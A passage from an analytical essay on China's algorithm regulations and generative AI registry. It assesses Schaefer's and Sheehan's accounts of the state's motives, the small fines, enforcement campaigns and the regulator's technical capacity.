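- just over half of the tools were general-purpose AI or software for making images, sound and video, while education (222) and health (203) were the largest specific fields;
- Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek three, so a company's number of entries says little about how inventive it is;
- entities with ties to the state held about 22 percent of the tools;
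- thirteen foreign multinationals held 19 entries, or 0.5 percent.

Schaefer described her findings as preliminary, and some are less certain than they appear. She used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by field, then checked 500 of its choices. She identified state ties through bulk searches of official databases, and counted companies as having such ties even if a state fund held only a small stake. She also gives China's three state telecom companies a total of 75 tools, but her figures for each (41, 38 and 6) add up to 85.

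Schaefer wrote that the CAC was "approving" 250 to 300 tools a month. That word fits the newer registration system, which involves tests before launch, but about 86 percent of her entries came from the older system, where acceptance was largely a formality. Her monthly figure is therefore a better measure of how fast companies were filing than of how many tools officials had vetted.

Schaefer thought the registry revealed a "chaotic, all-out scramble" in which the big companies each built their own basic models to avoid depending on a rival's. She concluded that DeepSeek was more an inevitability than an anomaly. The records show a crowded field, but they can't be used to judge the tools' quality. Schaefer guessed that most of the 971 tools described as "large models" were lightly altered copies of a few leading ones. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, which also used registration data,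 similarly described "a free-for-all, not a central plan", though it said local governments help shape where the industry clusters.

Schaefer expected competition to move from basic models to products built on them, and said the shift should show up in the registry. Later totals for the newer system allow a partial check. Generative AI services file nationally, while apps and functions that run on a model already on file register locally, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts the two groups separately. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), with the 2024 totals worked out by subtraction. The latest figures come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

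| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Apps and functions more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while services grew by two-thirds, which fits Schaefer's forecast. The slowdown she expected in basic models isn't visible, since companies filed more services in those ten months (497) than in all of 2025 (446). But services include more than basic models, so the totals can't show whether basic models slowed. The totals also leave out the older system, which supplied most of her 3,739 entries.

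In July 2026 the authorities announced filings for seven on-phone services, including Apple's AI features, according to Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Apple's filing fits Schaefer's earlier finding that foreign firms mostly registered AI to support products they already sold in China.

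## What she thought the state wanted and could enforce

Schaefer gave her main account of the state's motives in January 2022, when the final text came out. She told Sixth Tone that the rules reflected worries already widespread in Chinese society, and listed control of online content, the ageing population, the transparency of big tech companies and anti-competitive behaviour. She also thought officials were acting before algorithms could "corrode social unity" or worsen market problems.

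### Fake news and the elderly

Much of her evidence came from what the CAC had added since the August draft. She singled out a ban on fake news as one of the most striking additions, and a new article on elderly users fitted her point about the ageing population.

The fake news ban in Article 13 is narrower than she made it sound. She described it as a ban on algorithms "sharing" fake news, but in the English version by Toner and colleagues, companies may not "generate or synthesize" it. The article restricts sharing by source, so platforms may not pass on news from publishers outside a range that the state sets. It protects the state's control over who publishes news at least as much as it protects the truth. If a blogger accurately reported a chemical spill before any approved outlet did, an app that pushed the report to people nearby would probably break Article 13.

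The ban also had a precedent. DigiChina's editors noted that it parallels a clause in the CAC's 2019 rules on online audio and video. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan connects those rules to Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app that topped Apple's Chinese app store within days of its launch in August 2019. Users worried about their privacy and about faked videos, and the CAC issued the rules by November.

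That domestic history complicates Schaefer's boldest inference, that Beijing had watched fake news divide the United States and wanted to prevent the same thing in China. Some circumstantial evidence supports her. Sheehan found that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The coverage included a faked clip of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had helped to make and a US military project to detect fake videos. Chinese journalists and policy analysts were certainly following the American debate, but they were mostly learning about a technology. This doesn't show that they had concluded fake news had split American society.

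The official explanations don't link the regulations to American fake news. A question-and-answer document from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Pekingnology translated, names threats to "ideological security", fairness and users' rights. The CAC's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a longer explanation from March 2022, mentions other countries' struggles with algorithms but not American fake news. Officials may have held the view without writing it down, so her inference is plausible but unproven.

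It was also close to her own opinion. Around spring 2024, she told Georgetown University's podcast that anonymous free speech had given the United States "a pretty toxic information environment" that was slowly "corroding social stability". But she called Chinese-style control "the other extreme" and didn't think it was the right answer for democracies.

Her reading of the article on the elderly is easier to accept. Article 19 requires companies to consider what old people need when they travel, see a doctor, shop or deal with paperwork, and to watch for fraud against them. The CAC's March 2022 explanation lists the elderly alongside minors, workers and consumers as groups with rules of their own. As she said, the article addresses a present worry, though a modest one that has little to do with the economic strain of an ageing population.

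A late addition can also have a purely bureaucratic cause. The final text gained an article against monopolistic uses of algorithms, which matches another item on Schaefer's list. Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for the article when it joined as a signatory. It was already pursuing the big platforms over monopoly, so the article may reflect the regulator's agenda as well as a social worry.

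### Who chooses the news

We can't infer much about why officials began regulating algorithms from what they added last. Sheehan starts his account in December 2016, when ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming gave an interview to the business magazine *Caijing*. ByteDance's Toutiao had become China's most popular news app that year. Zhang said that its algorithm simply matched people with whatever interested them. He rejected the idea that the company should teach its users values or needed an editor-in-chief.

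The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, replied on 23 December that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms three days running, first under the title "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content". In the next article it accused them of trapping readers in an "information cocoon", where they never see another point of view. That December Toutiao replaced its feed of social news with a channel promoting the Party's line. But in April 2018 the CAC still made app stores stop offering Toutiao for three weeks, the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app, and Zhang apologised in public.

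Sheehan argues that the main cause of the regulation was the Party's loss of control over which stories got prominence. The Party had largely decided this since 1949, and when a newspaper or website featured the wrong story, officials could hold a person responsible. Toutiao let software choose the stories instead. Other complaints had nothing to do with politics. A state television programme accused Toutiao of showing users shady medical ads, and an employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that whenever user numbers dipped, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered.

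In Sheehan's account, the duties on content came first, and user rights and limits on business practices seem to have been added during drafting. Schaefer also put content control first in her list, and in 2023 she named information cocoons and disinformation among the concerns behind the rules. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Hers is a good description of the finished text, which covers far more than news, while Sheehan's better explains why the CAC, an agency that grew out of the propaganda system, wrote it.

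His account also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the draft. One article forbids companies to use algorithms to hide information or influence public opinion, while others require them to suppress harmful material and promote "positive energy". Mike Masnick, who criticised the draft on the technology blog Techdirt, asked how a platform could possibly avoid influencing public opinion. If the Party was objecting to companies choosing the news for themselves, the contradiction mostly disappears, because a platform may then promote a story for the state's purposes but not for its own.

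The CAC's other statements from the period suggest the same thing. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) translates a plan that nine agencies issued between the draft and the final text. According to DigiChina, the plan emphasized business responsibility and "party-state priorities", and its recipients included party propaganda departments. The March 2022 explanation gives the "national security risks" of services that can sway opinion as the reason for their extra filing duties.

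### Sweet and sour

In April 2023, Schaefer said in a Sinica episode that The China Project transcribed that almost all Chinese internet policy contains "a little bit of sweet and a little bit of sour". The sour is the demand for socialist values and state control over information, and the sweet is consumer protection, which she called "strong and genuine". She complained that foreign observers see the censorship, which is real, and then dismiss the privacy rules as fake.

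Schaefer argues for taking the rules seriously because of the state's incentives. Under Chinese privacy law "the government gets a pass", she said on the Georgetown podcast, so the state gives up nothing when it enforces the law against a company. Sheehan reaches nearly the same conclusion, that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but no comparable protection from the party-state.

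Her phrase for the state's position, "every incentive", is a little too strong, because officials also want the companies to prosper. In its March 2022 explanation, the CAC commits to giving security and development equal weight, and cites the right to choose or delete user tags as an example of balancing several parties' interests. That suggests the companies' interests counted even in a clause that appears to benefit only users.

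Users can limit what a company may do with their profiles, but this has no effect on the state's access to their data. If a woman turns off personalised recommendations in a shopping app and deletes the tag "pregnancy", the company may no longer use the tag to decide what she sees. But because China requires real-name registration, she opened her account with a phone number that leads back to her identity card. The law also requires the company to keep network records and help the police and other agencies with inspections.

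Schaefer called the absence of anonymity a core principle of Chinese internet rules, and said it extends even to smart cars, each of which needs a chip registered to its owner. Jeremy Daum, the other guest on the 2023 podcast, compared the arrangement to street cameras, because nobody watches all the time but officials can go back to the record when something happens.

Masnick thought the regulations' appealing provisions could themselves become a tool of repression. He believed Beijing wanted transparency so that it could more closely control what people see and intimidate companies that spread unwelcome information. His argument is persuasive about disclosure to officials, since companies file security assessments that only the government reads. It is less persuasive about user control, because he said this would be easy to abuse but didn't explain how.

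Switching off personalisation could give the Party more influence over what a person sees. Without the company's profile guiding her recommendations, she gets more of what everyone else gets, such as the front page and the hot topics, where Article 11 requires "mainstream" content. These are the parts of the app that the Party finds easiest to shape. Nothing in the record shows that the CAC designed the opt-out for this purpose, and European regulators want a similar switch for quite different reasons.

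Bundtzen (2022) went further in *What China's Sweeping Algorithm Regulation means for Digital Governance Globally*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism. She argued that any choice users had would stay within the limits of what the Party considers positive. She also warned that officials could examine tags, keywords and logs to follow the "mood" of society. The first point is right about content but doesn't apply to the rules on prices or couriers' pay. The second describes a real power, but the Provisions give officials access through inspections and don't create a constant feed of user data. Bundtzen also credits the rules with a ban on discriminatory user tags, which the CAC had dropped from the final version.

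### A fine worth 18 seconds

The draft capped fines at 30,000 yuan, then about $4,600, which was a weak way to protect consumers if that was the state's aim. Creemers told DigiChina that this was the most the CAC could set. Since 1996, Chinese law had barred ministries from imposing larger fines for business-related breaches of their own rules. The limit had not kept up with the economy, and he expected it to rise soon.

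The legal ceiling on fines set by ministries rose on 15 November 2021, one day before the CAC adopted the final text. A State Council notice let ministries set fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no higher law yet covered the matter, or 200,000 where a breach harmed people's life and health or financial security. The Provisions' new maximum was also 100,000. The notice doesn't mention algorithms, so the connection is an inference, but the CAC appears to have gone to the legal ceiling in both the draft and the final text. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a tougher attitude.

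The new maximum fine is still trivial for a large platform. Meituan reported revenue of about 179 billion yuan for 2021, or roughly 5,700 yuan a second, so it took in the amount of the fine about every 18 seconds.

The two additions that Schaefer stressed don't carry even that penalty. Article 32 leaves breaches of the clauses on fake news and the elderly to other laws, as it does for those on workers and prices. Where a fine does apply, officials can also order a company to suspend "information updates" if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. A news feed that can't update is close to useless, so a suspension would cost a company far more than 100,000 yuan. The CAC also took Toutiao out of the app stores in 2018, long before it had any rules written for algorithms.

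### Failing fast

Schaefer's best-known remark about enforcement is that Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often", much as start-ups do. She was speaking about internet regulation in general, in the 2023 podcast. In a one-party system, she said, officials can publish a broad or unfinished rule, see what goes wrong and revise it without a long political fight. Such a rule may be little more than a statement of intent, with no strong way to enforce it yet. European and American lawmakers take years over a text because it is hard to change later.

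She also described how regulators settle the vague parts of a rule. Companies try to comply, then the CAC or another regulator tells them to do it differently, and a later text may or may not include the correction. She called this "regulation via enforcement or implementation". She was talking about labels on machine-made content in the draft rules for generative AI, so the remark is weak evidence of her view of the Provisions.

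Her description still fits the Provisions fairly well. Sheehan describes the same habit of leaving rules vague and thinks it is often deliberate, because it lets regulators try several interventions and keep the ones that work. In his example, the CAC's December 2019 rules on online content told platforms to respect users' right to choose without explaining what that meant. The Provisions then specified an off switch and control over tags. The filing test followed her second pattern, since companies learned who had to file mostly from practice.

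Schaefer's start-up comparison fits the rules on prices better than the political ones, though even on prices "fast" is doubtful. The ban on unreasonable price differences took effect in March 2022, and the agencies announced more detailed pricing rules only in January 2026. Some of the vague political phrases don't look like early versions of clearer ones. Barrett suggested in September 2021 that the CAC was unlikely ever to define terms such as "positive energy", because loose wording lets officials act when they like and makes companies censor themselves for fear of crossing an invisible line. The final text left that phrase undefined.

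### What the CAC understands

Officials can correct companies case by case only if they can tell what needs correcting. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at ABI Research, told Barrett that inspectors can't test an algorithm the way they crash-test a car. He doubted that the government had the expertise, since tech companies hire the best programmers. Even if an algorithm passed a review, officials would struggle to track how it behaved afterwards.

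The *Wall Street Journal* reported a meeting that seems to support him. According to Sheehan, who cites the report, CAC officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language. This was only one meeting, and the account makes the company look clever and the regulator slow, but it agrees with what Schaefer said about the CAC's struggles with data security. By 2024, though, she thought the agency had become much more sophisticated, and she added that no regulator anywhere was handling data flows well.

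The CAC also relies on outsiders for expertise it lacks. Sheehan found that officials may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, and sometimes ask them to write parts of it. In early 2019 the agency had an industry alliance set up a technical committee, which worked on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes with companies and universities. Sheehan and Du see the registry as another way for officials to learn. Before it existed, they wrote, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". They recalled that observers had once called China's internet censorship futile too, but that the state had gradually tightened it until it worked well enough for its purposes.

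Schaefer's description of that censorship suggests why officials' limited technical expertise may not matter much for controlling content. They can see that the wrong story is at the top of a list without understanding the model that ranked it. Most people use a handful of platforms, and the state makes those companies hire the censors and build the filters, then disciplines the ones that let too much through.

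A delivery deadline is much harder to check. To tell whether a dispatch system has been learning from riders who jump red lights, an inspector needs the data behind the deadline and someone who can interpret it. The doubts about the CAC's expertise therefore matter most for the sweet part of the rules.

### Campaigns

In practice the CAC has relied on campaigns, announcing a list of problems and a deadline. The first for algorithms began on 8 April 2022, five weeks after the Provisions took effect, and was due to run until early December. As Bundtzen describes the plan, companies were to evaluate and correct their own algorithms, while the CAC inspected some of them on site and oversaw the filings. Schaefer described a similar process a year later, in which the company makes the first attempt and the regulator corrects it.

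A second campaign ran from late 2024 into early 2025 and again began with platforms checking themselves. The CAC's third campaign, in May 2026, led Meituan to promise its 13 measures. Three campaigns in about four years show that officials kept acting on the Provisions after publishing them. They also suggest that earlier corrections hadn't lasted, at least on dispatch, where Ele.me and Meituan had been announcing improvements since 2020. A company that fixes its system for an inspection has little reason to keep it fixed if the largest fine is 100,000 yuan and violating the article on workers carries no fine.

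The CAC has been more willing to punish companies over content. In September 2025 it summoned Toutiao and UCWeb, Alibaba's browser company, over alleged content violations, and said it had recently penalised both, according to PYMNTS (2025), which cites Reuters. The report doesn't connect the penalties to the Provisions, and one case can't establish that enforcement is weaker for the rules protecting couriers and shoppers. But the case is consistent with Daum's comment on the 2023 podcast that Chinese rules for new industries are often aspirational, except on speech, where breaking them has "very real consequences".
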